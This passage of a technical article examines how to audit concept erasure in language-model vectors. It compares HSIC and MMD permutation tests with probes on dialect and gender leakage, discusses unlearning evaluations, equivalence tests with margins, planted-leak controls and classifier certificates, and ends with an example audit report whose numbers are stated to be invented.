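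They also report that held-out HSIC fell at least 84-fold on DIAL-MENTION and 67-fold on DIAL-SENTIMENT compared with unerased BERT. These ratios allow for sampling error by dividing the lower end of a 90% bootstrap interval for BERT by the upper end for the erased vectors. But HSIC is a squared MMD, so an 84-fold drop in HSIC is only about a ninefold drop in MMD. The eraser was also trained to reduce HSIC with the same type of kernel, so it should score best on this measure.

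Probe accuracy fell much less. On unerased BERT vectors of DIAL-MENTION, the probes of Akbari and colleagues scored about 80%, or 30 points above chance. On the erased vectors, the best probe of Simai and colleagues scored 57.3%, about 7 points above chance. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different probes, but it suggests that erasure cut the probes' advantage over chance by a factor of about four.

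Simai and colleagues prove in an appendix that two pairs of variables can have the same HSIC but different mutual information. They use this to argue against maximising HSIC to preserve information, but it is also a reason not to read an 84-fold drop in HSIC as an 84-fold reduction in leakage. Showing that leakage is small requires other evidence, such as an equivalence test against a stated margin.

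The test results for tweets encoded with BERT can't be carried over to the paper's headline result, which concerns gender in the biographies. For the biographies, the researchers report probes but no permutation test. The test results also can't be carried over to GPT-2, DeepSeek and LLaMA, which appear in the trade-off curves, or to other values of $\lambda$, since each value gives a different eraser. At one of the LLaMA settings the researchers highlight, a probe still recovered gender about 63% of the time, against 53.7% for always guessing the majority.

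### A leak that the probe found first

The 57.3% on DIAL-MENTION came from a nearest-neighbour probe. The two dialects are about equally common there, so always guessing the more common one scores 50.1%. The researchers don't report the size of the probe's test set, but with 1,000 tweets the result would be about 4.5 standard errors above chance, and about 300 tweets would give 80% power to detect accuracy that high. The HSIC test never rejected independence with 1,000 tweets.

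Picking the best of 12 probes can't explain a result 7 points above chance. The researchers trained a neural network with three random starts, a support vector machine with seven settings, and a nearest-neighbour classifier with two. If all 12 had guessed independently on 1,000 tweets, the best would have scored about 2.6 points above chance on average.

The comparison is unfair to HSIC in one respect, because the probe was trained on a separate set of labelled vectors. HSIC used only the 1,000 tweets in the test and a kernel chosen without looking at the leak. An auditor who had only 1,000 labelled vectors and split them in half to train and test a probe couldn't expect the same accuracy.

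The two methods also look for different patterns. A nearest-neighbour probe can pick up differences between dialects that change from one small region to the next, whereas a wide Gaussian kernel averages over such regions. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, prove a bound that makes this more precise. They study how well a language model predicts the next token, but the argument also works for concept labels:

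$$\text{accuracy}-\text{accuracy on unrelated labels}\;\le\;C_f\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}}.$$

The factor $C_f$ is small if the prediction rule $f$ usually gives nearby vectors the same prediction, and large if its predictions change abruptly. A low HSIC therefore restricts what smooth rules can predict much more than what jagged ones can, and nearest neighbours is a very jagged rule. The eraser had also been trained to hide the patterns that a Gaussian kernel detects best.

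Duplicates could also explain the accuracy of 57.3%. It would be enough for about 15% of the test tweets to have near-copies in the training set, such as retweets or similar tweets by the same author. This would fit the ranking of the probes too, since the neural network is less suited to matching individual vectors and reached only 52.9%. The support vector machine's 56.0% fits both. Removing near-duplicates and splitting the data by author would distinguish between the two explanations.

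### A leak that only the test found

On DIAL-SENTIMENT, by contrast, the three types of probe scored between 62.4% and 64.1%, close to the 63.1% from always guessing the majority class. Scores this close to the baseline usually count as complete erasure in erasure papers, but HSIC rejected independence in half of the tests with 5,000 tweets.

The class sizes probably explain much of this. Standard American English makes up 63.07% of the tweets, so a probe can beat the majority guess only if it finds a region where the African-American English class is more than $63.07/36.93\approx1.71$ times as dense as the Standard American English class. HSIC can respond to smaller differences.

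A surprisingly large leak could stay below that threshold. Suppose every African-American English vector falls in some region A, and so do 58.55% of the Standard American English vectors. Inside A the two dialects are then equally common, because $0.6307\times0.5855\approx0.3693$. Outside A, every tweet is in Standard American English. No classifier can have an accuracy above 63.07%, but a rule that predicts African-American English inside A and Standard American English outside it has a balanced accuracy of

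$$\tfrac12(1+0.4145)\approx71\%.$$

This is the worst case for the dataset, not an estimate of the actual leak. But it means an accuracy of 63% is compatible with anything from no leak to a balanced accuracy of 71%. The researchers could narrow this range by reporting balanced accuracy at a suitable cutoff, or AUC, for the probes they have already trained.

The probes may also have had too little power. A dependence can be real but too weak for a probe to learn from its training set, while HSIC combines weak evidence from all pairs of tweets. The published accuracies can't distinguish this explanation from the effect of the class sizes, but AUC could. If the probes' AUC is also near 0.5, they failed to learn the leak, and if it is clearly higher, they learned it but their accuracy didn't show it.

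### How other erasure papers measure leakage

Akbari and colleagues test their eraser, Obliviator, by training a neural network with two hidden layers three times and a support vector machine with seven settings, then reporting the highest accuracy of the ten probes. Choosing the highest raises the measured leakage, so a maximum near chance is better evidence of erasure than a single probe near chance. They also run the eraser several times and report the worst run. Simai and colleagues follow much of this protocol, but they report the one of five random seeds that best balances utility and leakage, so another run of their eraser may well leak more.

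In the Obliviator protocol, the researchers run the eraser in rounds until probe accuracy is close to chance, which weakens the final result. If the process finishes, those probes will be near chance by construction, so other attackers are more informative. On the biographies, the researchers also tried a network with five hidden layers and random forests of three depths, and these recovered less than the standard ten probes did.

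They also made an unusual check of whether the five-layer network could fit its own training data. A flexible network can often memorise even random labels if the vectors are far enough apart. As erasure progressed, the network's training accuracy fell almost to chance, which suggests that the two classes overlapped closely. The researchers warn that this result depends on how flexible the network is. Training difficulties could also cause the low accuracy, as they had already made the results of neural-network probes misleading for the single-step eraser.

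Other papers rely on probes in different ways:

- *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023), which introduced KRaM, reports how accurately a probe predicts dialect from tweets and gender from GloVe word vectors.
- Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023), in *TaCo*, break the representation into about 20 components and delete those that matter most for gender. They judge independence by whether a neural network can still predict gender.
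- Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, score a concept by how much a fitted probe improves on the best constant prediction. Their main choices are logistic and least-squares probes, for which a score of zero means linear guardedness on that sample.
- Saillenfest and Lemberger train their eraser by minimising MMD but evaluate it with nonlinear probes.

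In *TaCo*, Jourdan and colleagues claim more than their probe result supports when they write that their method destroys information, so that "no model can access it". Deleting a component destroys the information that only that component contained, but the remaining components can still carry information about gender, separately or in combination. One network's failure to predict gender from them doesn't rule that out.

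Of these six erasure papers, only the one by Simai and colleagues appears to include a formal test of independence. Six papers are too few to show how rare such tests are in the field. The extra work is unlikely to be the obstacle, at least for erasers that minimise HSIC or MMD. Developers of these erasers already have code for the statistic, and shuffling the labels of a few thousand held-out vectors takes far less computation than training another set of probes.

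### HSIC in the evaluation of unlearning

Researchers also use HSIC to evaluate machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training examples from a model. These evaluations test whether the model still responds to those examples as if it had been trained on them, so the results don't transfer directly to concept erasure.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence*, test whether a model has forgotten a set of examples that it should have forgotten. They split the set at random into two halves, compute HSIC between the model's activations on the two halves, shuffle one half 200 times, and collect the resulting values. They repeat this for a set known to be in the training data and a set known to be outside it. They count the target set as forgotten if its values are closer to those of the outside set than to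 those of the training set.

They tested 100 target sets of 1,000 images for each model, using final-layer activations from image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. A model retrained from scratch without the images passed 87% of the time, while a model treated with an unlearning method called Unroll passed 3% of the time. A standard attack for recognising training examples had a success rate of 0.30 on both models, so it did not reveal that Unroll had failed.

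Despite the name, this procedure doesn't test independence. The split is random, so the original pairing of images is no more meaningful than any shuffled one, and an ordinary permutation test would have nothing to find. HSIC here uses similarities within the first half and within the second, but never between them. If $a$ and $b$ are the average similarities within the two halves and each half has $n$ images, the shuffled values average about

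$$\frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{n}.$$

The method therefore compares how spread out the activations are at the chosen bandwidth. This spread can be a useful sign of familiarity, but Zhang and colleagues interpret it as dependence between examples, which is a different property.

Their smallest p-value, $4.7\times10^{-11}$, also needs care. It comes from comparing two sets of shuffled values to show that training examples give higher values than unseen ones. The 200 values in each set come from the same images, so they aren't 200 independent observations. More shuffles would make the p-value smaller without adding any data. The 20 subsamples of Simai and colleagues avoid this problem because each contains different tweets.

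The calibration is the best part of the design, and erasure audits could copy it. Zhang and colleagues also ran their method on sets whose status they knew. For most models, it classified these sets with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.85 or more. For a method called Sparsity, the score was only 0.62, so that model's pass rate of 51% is unreliable. For a smaller network with 10% of the training data removed, the score rose with sample size, from 0.61 with 400 images per set to 0.82 with 2,000.

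Shkabrii and colleagues use HSIC to train a language model to forget, by making its internal vectors independent of the tokens that follow. Seven of their eight benchmarks measure forgetting through the model's behaviour, such as its answers to questions. The eighth uses a statistical test from Pawelczyk and others (2025), in which experimenters add random noise to some training examples, apply the unlearning method, and check whether the noise still correlates with the model's gradients. Their method made the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's original utility, compared with 63% for the best alternative.

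This test has two advantages over the one on erased tweets. It doesn't use the statistic that training minimised, and the experimenters know exactly what noise they added. Like an auditor who already knows the rule $|z_1|>1.36$, they don't have to search for an unknown pattern. Nobody has that knowledge for dialect or gender in a real representation.

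## What a non-rejection establishes, and how to show that leakage is small

If a valid permutation test on held-out vectors does not reject, an auditor can conclude only that the kinds of dependence the test detects with high power at that sample size are unlikely. How unlikely they are depends on the test's power and on how plausible the leak was before the test.

Take the variance example with 768 coordinates, tested with MMD at the median bandwidth. Suppose the auditor starts out thinking that independence and this particular leak are equally likely. At level 0.05, the test fails to reject 95% of the time under independence. Under the leak, it fails to reject with probability one minus the power. Bayes' rule then gives:

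| Vectors per class | Power | Probability of the leak after a non-rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 49.7% |
| 22,000 | 80% | 17% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 1% |

With 1,000 vectors per class, the auditor learns almost nothing from a non-rejection. With 35,000, a non-rejection is strong evidence, but only against this leak and others at least as easy to detect, because the calculation uses the test's power, and a test has no single power against every possible dependence.

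### Why no test covers every leak

Janssen (2000) proved in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* that any test has power well above its level in only a limited set of directions, where a direction is a way for the class distributions to differ. Two directions are orthogonal if the changes they make to the density are uncorrelated. For example, when the coordinates are independent, a change in the variance of $z_1$ is orthogonal to a change in the variance of $z_2$.

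Let $K$ be the strength of a leak, in standard errors, as seen by a test designed for that leak alone. Such a test has power $\Phi(K-1.645)$ at level 0.05, so $K=2.49$ gives 80%. For any test of level $\alpha$ and any collection of orthogonal leaks of strength $K$, Janssen's bound is

$$\sum_i(\text{power}_i-\alpha)^2\;\le\;\alpha(1-\alpha)\left(e^{K^2}-1\right).$$

The proof resembles Pythagoras' theorem. Under independence, the decision to reject has variance at most $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. Each gain in power against an orthogonal leak accounts for part of that variance, and the parts sum to at most the total.

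At level 0.05 and $K=2.49$, the right-hand side is about 23. A test can therefore reach 80% power against at most 40 orthogonal leaks of this strength, whatever its design. With 768 independent normal coordinates, the classes could differ in any of 768 variances and 294,528 covariances, all in orthogonal directions. A test that treated them all equally would have at most 5.9% power against each one, although a test designed for any single one would have 80%.

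Janssen states the theorem for goodness-of-fit tests, which compare one sample with a known distribution. The same limit applies to two-sample tests, because someone who knew the distribution of class 0 could simulate the class-0 sample and use any two-sample test as a goodness-of-fit test.

The guarantee for characteristic kernels still holds. For any fixed leak, $K$ grows with the sample, and the test eventually detects the leak. But at each sample size there are other, weaker leaks that the test will almost certainly miss and a more specialised test would detect. Janssen concludes that statisticians should learn which alternatives their tests detect best and choose tests according to the alternatives they expect. For an audit of a linear eraser, this is a reason to avoid tests that mainly detect differences in means.

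Guarantees of power therefore require assumptions about the distributions. Ribero and colleagues prove that their tests detect every difference whose divergence exceeds a threshold, but only for pairs of distributions that satisfy a smoothness condition. Even under the most favourable version of that condition, the threshold shrinks no faster than $N^{-1/6}$, where $N$ is the number of vectors used to estimate the density ratio, so halving it takes at least 64 times as many vectors.

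### Erasers that can be undone

An eraser can't remove any dependence if it applies one fixed, injective function $r$ to every vector without looking at the label. Injective means that $r$ maps different vectors to different outputs, so X can be computed from Z as $X=r^{-1}(Z)$. If Z were independent of C, X would be too. So if X depended on C, Z still does, and a non-rejection on Z is a false negative.

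Shrinking a coordinate is one such map. If an eraser divides $z_1$ by 100 in the variance example, the best possible accuracy stays at 66%, but MMD at the median bandwidth would need about two trillion vectors per class instead of 22,000.

Simai and colleagues tried undoing such maps in toxicity experiments on internal vectors from the language model Qwen2.5-7B. One method they compared, MiMiC, uses an affine map to match the mean and covariance of one class to those of another. New probes trained on its output recovered toxicity 71.3% of the time, almost exactly the rate achievable from topic alone. After they applied the inverse map, new probes reached 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for untouched vectors. Their own method passes each vector through a 512-coordinate code and has no inverse, so probe accuracy stayed at 77.1%.

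The experiment used probes rather than a kernel test, and it illustrates the argument above imperfectly. On two other invertible methods, probes scored 99.2% and 100%, well above the score for untouched vectors. A single fixed map can't add information about toxicity, so those methods' maps probably depended on the label.

Erasers that use the label are an exception. In the variance example, an eraser that halves $z_1$ for every class-1 vector makes the two class distributions identical, even though anyone who knows the class can reverse the change. But such an eraser needs the correct label for every new vector, which is unavailable in most applications.

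An auditor should look for an inverse before running any test. For an affine eraser, checking whether the matrix has full rank is enough. For a neural eraser, the auditor can train a second network to rebuild X from Z, without giving it the label, and run the tests on both Z and the rebuilt vectors. The rebuilt vectors are a function of Z, so any dependence in them is also in Z.

### Planting a leak of known size

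The most practical way to find out what a test could have detected is to give it something to detect. Running it on entirely unerased vectors is too easy, but the auditor can mix a small share of them back in:

1. Choose a share, such as 5%, and pick that share of the test examples at random from each class.
2. Replace their erased vectors with the unerased ones, and keep their real labels.
3. Shuffle the labels among all the other examples, so that the planted vectors are the only source of dependence.
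4. Run the whole test, including any combination of bandwidths, and record whether it rejects.
5. Repeat this about 200 times for each share, and report the smallest share that the test detects at least 80% of the time.

Without step 3, a real leak in the erased vectors would also help the test reject, making the planted share look easier to detect than it is. With 200 repetitions, a rejection rate of 80% has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points.

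The smallest detectable share of unerased vectors can be converted to a total variation distance between the classes. If a share $s$ of the vectors is unerased and the rest carry no information about the concept, the distance is $s$ times its value before erasure. Gender was almost perfectly predictable from the unerased BERT biographies, so a share of 5% gives a distance of about 0.05, and the best possible classifier would reach a balanced accuracy of about 52.5%.

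MMD is also proportional to the share, so squared MMD falls with the square of the share, and the smallest detectable share shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Suppose a test needs 40 unerased vectors per class for 80% power. With 4,000 vectors per class, it would detect a share of about 10%, and detecting a share of 1% would take 400,000.

This control can greatly overstate the test's sensitivity to leakage, because unerased vectors usually differ in their class means, which MMD detects far more easily than the differences that a linear eraser leaves. In 768 dimensions, an auditor who planted only mean shifts could underestimate the required sample size by a factor of 100.

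The planted leaks should therefore resemble what the eraser may have left. One option is to apply LEACE to the unerased vectors before planting them, which leaves only their nonlinear dependence on the concept. Another is to shuffle the labels, then stretch the erased vectors of one class along a chosen direction, and to repeat this for directions of high and low variance. Unerased vectors can't be mixed in when Z and X have different numbers of coordinates, as with the 512-coordinate codes of Simai and colleagues, but stretching still works. Even varied controls cover only the leaks that the auditor thought of.

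### Testing for closeness

An ordinary test starts from independence and looks for evidence against it. An equivalence test starts from a leak of at least a stated size and looks for evidence against that. Pharmacologists developed such tests to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an established one. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, apply the idea to MMD, with the hypotheses

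$$H_0:\ \mathrm{MMD}\ge\theta\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ \mathrm{MMD}<\theta.$$

The margin $\theta$ is the smallest difference that the auditor considers unacceptable. Rejecting $H_0$ now counts in the eraser's favor, and the level limits how often the auditor wrongly concludes that the classes are close. If the sample is too small, the test is usually inconclusive, whereas an ordinary test would have given a reassuring non-rejection.

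Permutation can't supply the threshold. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains why in a related setting, where swapping labels changes the process that produced the data because the hypothesis allows the two distributions to differ. Liu and Gandy offer two replacements.

Their normal version relies on the fact that, when the classes differ, the estimate of squared MMD is approximately normal in large samples. It declares the classes close at level 0.05 if

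$$\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2-\theta^2}{\text{estimated standard error}}<-1.645.$$

The approximation fails when $\theta$ is small, because the estimate is no longer normal when the classes are nearly identical. The usual formula can also underestimate the standard error in that case.

The bootstrap version avoids this by using the triangle inequality. Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the class distributions and $\hat P_0$ and $\hat P_1$ the samples from them. Then

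$$\mathrm{MMD}(P_0,P_1)\le\mathrm{MMD}(P_0,\hat P_0)+\mathrm{MMD}(\hat P_0,\hat P_1)+\mathrm{MMD}(\hat P_1,P_1).$$

The middle term is the observed MMD, and the other two are sampling errors. To estimate the errors, the auditor resamples each class's sample with replacement, computes the MMD between each resample and its original, and adds the two values. The auditor repeats this many times and takes $\eta_{0.95}$ to be the 95th percentile of the sums. The auditor declares the classes close if the observed MMD plus $\eta_{0.95}$ is below $\theta$.

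Liu and Gandy compared the two versions at level 0.05, with 100 repetitions per setting. With two normal distributions that had different means, the normal version declared closeness too often when the true difference was exactly at the margin. The bootstrap version controlled its error rate but had less power. They saw the same contrast with images of handwritten digits, where one sample contained only ones and the other was a mixture of ones and threes. With 100 repetitions, an error rate of 5% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the experiments could miss a small excess. The theory for both versions applies to one fixed pair of distributions as the sample grows, and doesn't guarantee the error rate over all pairs at a given sample size.

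For concepts with many values, *Testing Semiparametric Model-Equivalence Hypotheses Based on the Characteristic Function* (Chen, Meintanis and Zhu, 2021) gives an equivalence test for independence. It uses the distance between the characteristic function of the pair (Z, C) and the product of the separate characteristic functions. With a Gaussian weight, this distance is HSIC with Gaussian kernels. The test also relies on a normal approximation, and Liu and Gandy point out that it has the same problem when the margin is small.

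### How the margin can hide a leak

Choosing the margin $\theta$ is the hardest part. Liu and Gandy suggest the smallest margin at which the test would have a chosen power, such as 80%, if the classes were identical. For the bootstrap version, this gives $\theta=\eta_{0.95}+\eta_{0.80}$. The rule is convenient, but the margin depends on the noise in the sample and not on how much leakage would do harm.

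In 768 dimensions this makes a great difference. With 1,000 vectors per class from the variance example and the median bandwidth, each class contributes a sampling error of about 0.025, so the rule gives a margin of about 0.10. The table compares it with three leaks:

| Leak | MMD | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Variance example | 0.0020 | 66% |
| Mean shift of 1 in one coordinate | 0.022 | 69% |
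| Mean shift of 4.6 in one coordinate | 0.10 | 99% |

The margin is so wide that a leak allowing 99% accuracy lies at its edge. In the first two rows, an auditor using the test would almost always conclude that the classes are close, and would be correct, since both MMD values are well below 0.10. But reporting only "equivalent at level 0.05" would badly mislead readers.

A margin needs calibration against differences that people can interpret. Chen and colleagues give a simple case with two normal variables that have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. With their Gaussian weight, the distance from independence is

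$$\pi\left(\frac12+\frac1{\sqrt{4-\rho^2}}-\frac4{\sqrt{16-\rho^2}}\right).$$

A margin of 0.001 therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1, and a margin of 0.027 to a correlation of about 0.5. These equivalences hold only for that pair of variables and that weight, and Chen and colleagues stress that the right threshold depends heavily on context.

Zhou and colleagues found that even pairs of distributions with the same MMD can be very unequal in practice. They held squared MMD at 0.005 for mixtures of normal distributions in 30 dimensions and ran ordinary two-sample tests with samples of 50. The p-values became smaller as the vectors within each distribution became more similar to one another. For a kernel with a maximum of 1, they propose the rescaled measure

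$$\frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2}{4-\|\mu_0\|^2-\|\mu_1\|^2},$$

where $\|\mu_c\|^2$ is the average similarity within class $c$. The denominator always lies between 2 and 4, so rescaling can change the comparison between two leaks by a factor of two at most. In the table above, the first two leaks allow similar accuracy, but their squared MMDs differ by a factor of more than 100.

Their suggestion to take the margin from a reference pair of distributions is more useful. An auditor can plant several leaks that would be unacceptable, compute the MMD of each, and use the smallest as $\theta$. If the variance example is one of them, $\theta$ is about 0.002, and the bootstrap test would need roughly 1.8 million vectors per class to declare even identical classes close. Their own test can't replace the bootstrap test, because its null hypothesis is that the distributions are close, so a non-rejection could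 mean either that they are close or that the test lacked power.

### What an upper bound on MMD rules out

The bootstrap test also provides an upper confidence bound. The smallest margin at which it would declare closeness is

$$U=\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}+\eta_{0.95},$$

and in large samples the true MMD is below $U$ with at least 95% confidence. Reporting $U$ spares the auditor from choosing a margin, and readers can compare it with their own.

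It also limits a whole family of adversaries. By the definition of MMD, for any score $f$ with kernel norm at most $B$,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[f(Z)\mid C=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(Z)\mid C=0]\big|\le B\cdot\mathrm{MMD}\le B\,U.$$

This covers every such function, including ones that nobody has thought of training. The condition on the norm is where the difficulty lies.

For the rule $|z_1|>1.36$, the difference in class averages is 0.323. With one coordinate, MMD in the variance example is about 0.31, so a function needs a norm of at least 1.05 to achieve the same difference. With 768 coordinates, MMD is about 0.002 and the norm must be at least 160. The rule itself has no finite norm, because it jumps from 0 to 1 and functions in the Gaussian kernel's space are smooth. With a typical choice such as $B=1$, the bound therefore limits the difference to 0.002 for functions with norm at most $B$, but it doesn't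 cover the rule, which is right 66% of the time.

Raising $B$ to 160 doesn't help unless $U$ is extremely small. With 1,000 vectors per class and no leak, $U$ would be about 0.087, which limits the difference to about 14, but a function with values between 0 and 1 already can't have a difference above 1.

The triangle inequality accounts for part of this looseness. In high dimensions, the auditor can get a tighter approximate 95% bound by adding 1.645 standard deviations, estimated from shuffled labels, to the unbiased estimate of squared MMD. With 1,000 vectors per class and an estimate of zero, the bound on MMD is about 0.008, eleven times tighter than $U$. This is slightly too low, because a real difference between the classes adds noise that shuffling doesn't reproduce. With this bound, showing that MMD is below 0.002 takes about 22,000 vectors per class instead of 1.8 million. But at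 1,000 per class, the bound still allows a difference of more than 1 for functions of norm 160.

No statistical refinement can turn such a bound into a limit on the best classifier. Suppose two lists each hold a trillion vectors drawn from the same continuous distribution, and class 0 picks its vectors at random from the first list and class 1 from the second. The lists have no vector in common, so an attacker who had both could identify the class every time. An auditor with 100,000 vectors per class would see two samples that seem to come from one distribution. The only clue would be a vector repeated within a class, which has about a 1% chance of occurring.

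A method that reliably gives an upper bound of 60% on every classifier's accuracy when the classes are identical would therefore give the same bound here, where it is wrong. Held-out accuracy can give a lower bound on the leak, but an upper bound requires an assumption about the distributions or a restriction on Z.

### Certificates for every classifier

*FARE* (2022) takes the second route. Its encoder is a decision tree, which sorts inputs into a limited number of cells and gives every input in a cell the same representation. Because of this restriction, a finite sample is enough to compute a high-probability upper bound on the unfairness of any downstream classifier.

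A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose Z is only the number of one of $k$ cells. A classifier can do nothing except choose which cells to assign to class 1, so there are just $2^k$ possible classifiers. Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error for each of them, and adding up the error probabilities covers them all at once. With $n$ vectors per class, none of them used to build the tree, the following holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$:

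$$\mathrm{TV}\le\widehat{\mathrm{TV}}+\sqrt{\frac{k\ln2+\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}},$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the observed cell frequencies in the two classes.

With 20 equally common cells, 10,000 vectors per class and no leak, $\widehat{\mathrm{TV}}$ would be about 0.025 by chance, and the margin at $\alpha=0.05$ would be 0.041. The auditor could then certify that no classifier has a balanced accuracy above 53.3%. The two lists of a trillion vectors don't invalidate this bound, because a cell number doesn't reveal which vector it came from.

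Reducing each vector to one of twenty cells discards information, and twenty cells are too few even to distinguish the 28 professions in the biographies. With 1,000 cells and the same sample, the guarantee would weaken to about 72%, and restoring it to 53% would take 500,000 vectors per class. *FARE* reports tight bounds on several datasets, with a balance between fairness and accuracy similar to that of earlier methods that had no practical guarantee. That is encouraging for a single prediction task, but less relevant to an eraser whose output has to go back into a language model, since later layers need a rich vector rather than a cell number. The guarantee also covers only classifiers whose sole information about the text is the cell.

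### If exact independence is never true

A common objection to tests of independence is that the null hypothesis is always false, so a large enough sample will always reject it. Liu and Gandy give this as one of their reasons for testing equivalence instead.

For erased text representations, the objection is largely right. There are finitely many texts of a given length, and each has its own probability in each class. A fixed eraser that doesn't use the label produces exact independence only if each group of texts it maps to the same vector is equally common in both classes. Training on a finite sample will almost never achieve this unless the eraser maps every text to the same vector, which destroys all other information too.

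The tests are still useful. A rejection with a modest sample shows that a particular statistic can detect the leak, and the sample size at which rejections begin gives a rough idea of the leak's strength, as in the subsamples of erased tweets. The objection weakens a non-rejection more. If the auditor was already almost sure that some dependence remained, a non-rejection shows only that the sample was too small for this test to find it. It is more useful to ask how large the dependence is, which takes a margin, a planted leak or a certificate to answer.

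Ribero and colleagues found the same problem in machine unlearning. A test for equality between an unlearned model and one retrained without the data to be forgotten can reject even when unlearning worked, because the unlearning method introduces harmless differences. They propose a relative test of whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model or to the original. An auditor comparing two erasers could similarly test which one leaves the smaller difference between the classes. This avoids choosing a margin, but the better eraser may still leak too much.

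### Reporting the result

A report should state what the auditor tested, what the test could have found, and how far the conclusion goes. Here is an example with invented numbers, for an eraser that leaves BERT vectors with 768 coordinates:

> Auditors tested whether the erased vectors depend on the recorded gender label, using 20,000 biographies per gender, one per person, that had not been used to fit the eraser or choose the tests. They ran two tests, each at a level of 0.025. A permutation test combining MMD at eight bandwidths did not reject independence (999 shuffles, p = 0.31), and neither did a test of a probe trained on separate data (AUC 0.503, p = 0.15). A network trained to rebuild the original vectors without the label did not make gender easier to predict. In control runs, the MMD test detected each of two planted leaks at least 80% of the time: leaving 5% of vectors unerased,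 which would let a classifier reach a balanced accuracy of 52.5%, and increasing the standard deviation in one direction by 50% for one gender, which would let it reach 60%. At the median bandwidth, the 95% upper bound on MMD was 0.019, which matches the MMD for a planted mean shift that would let a classifier reach 67%. Leaks of the planted kinds and sizes are therefore unlikely. However, the results do not show that the vectors are independent of gender, and they do not limit how well a classifier could predict gender from a different kind of leak.
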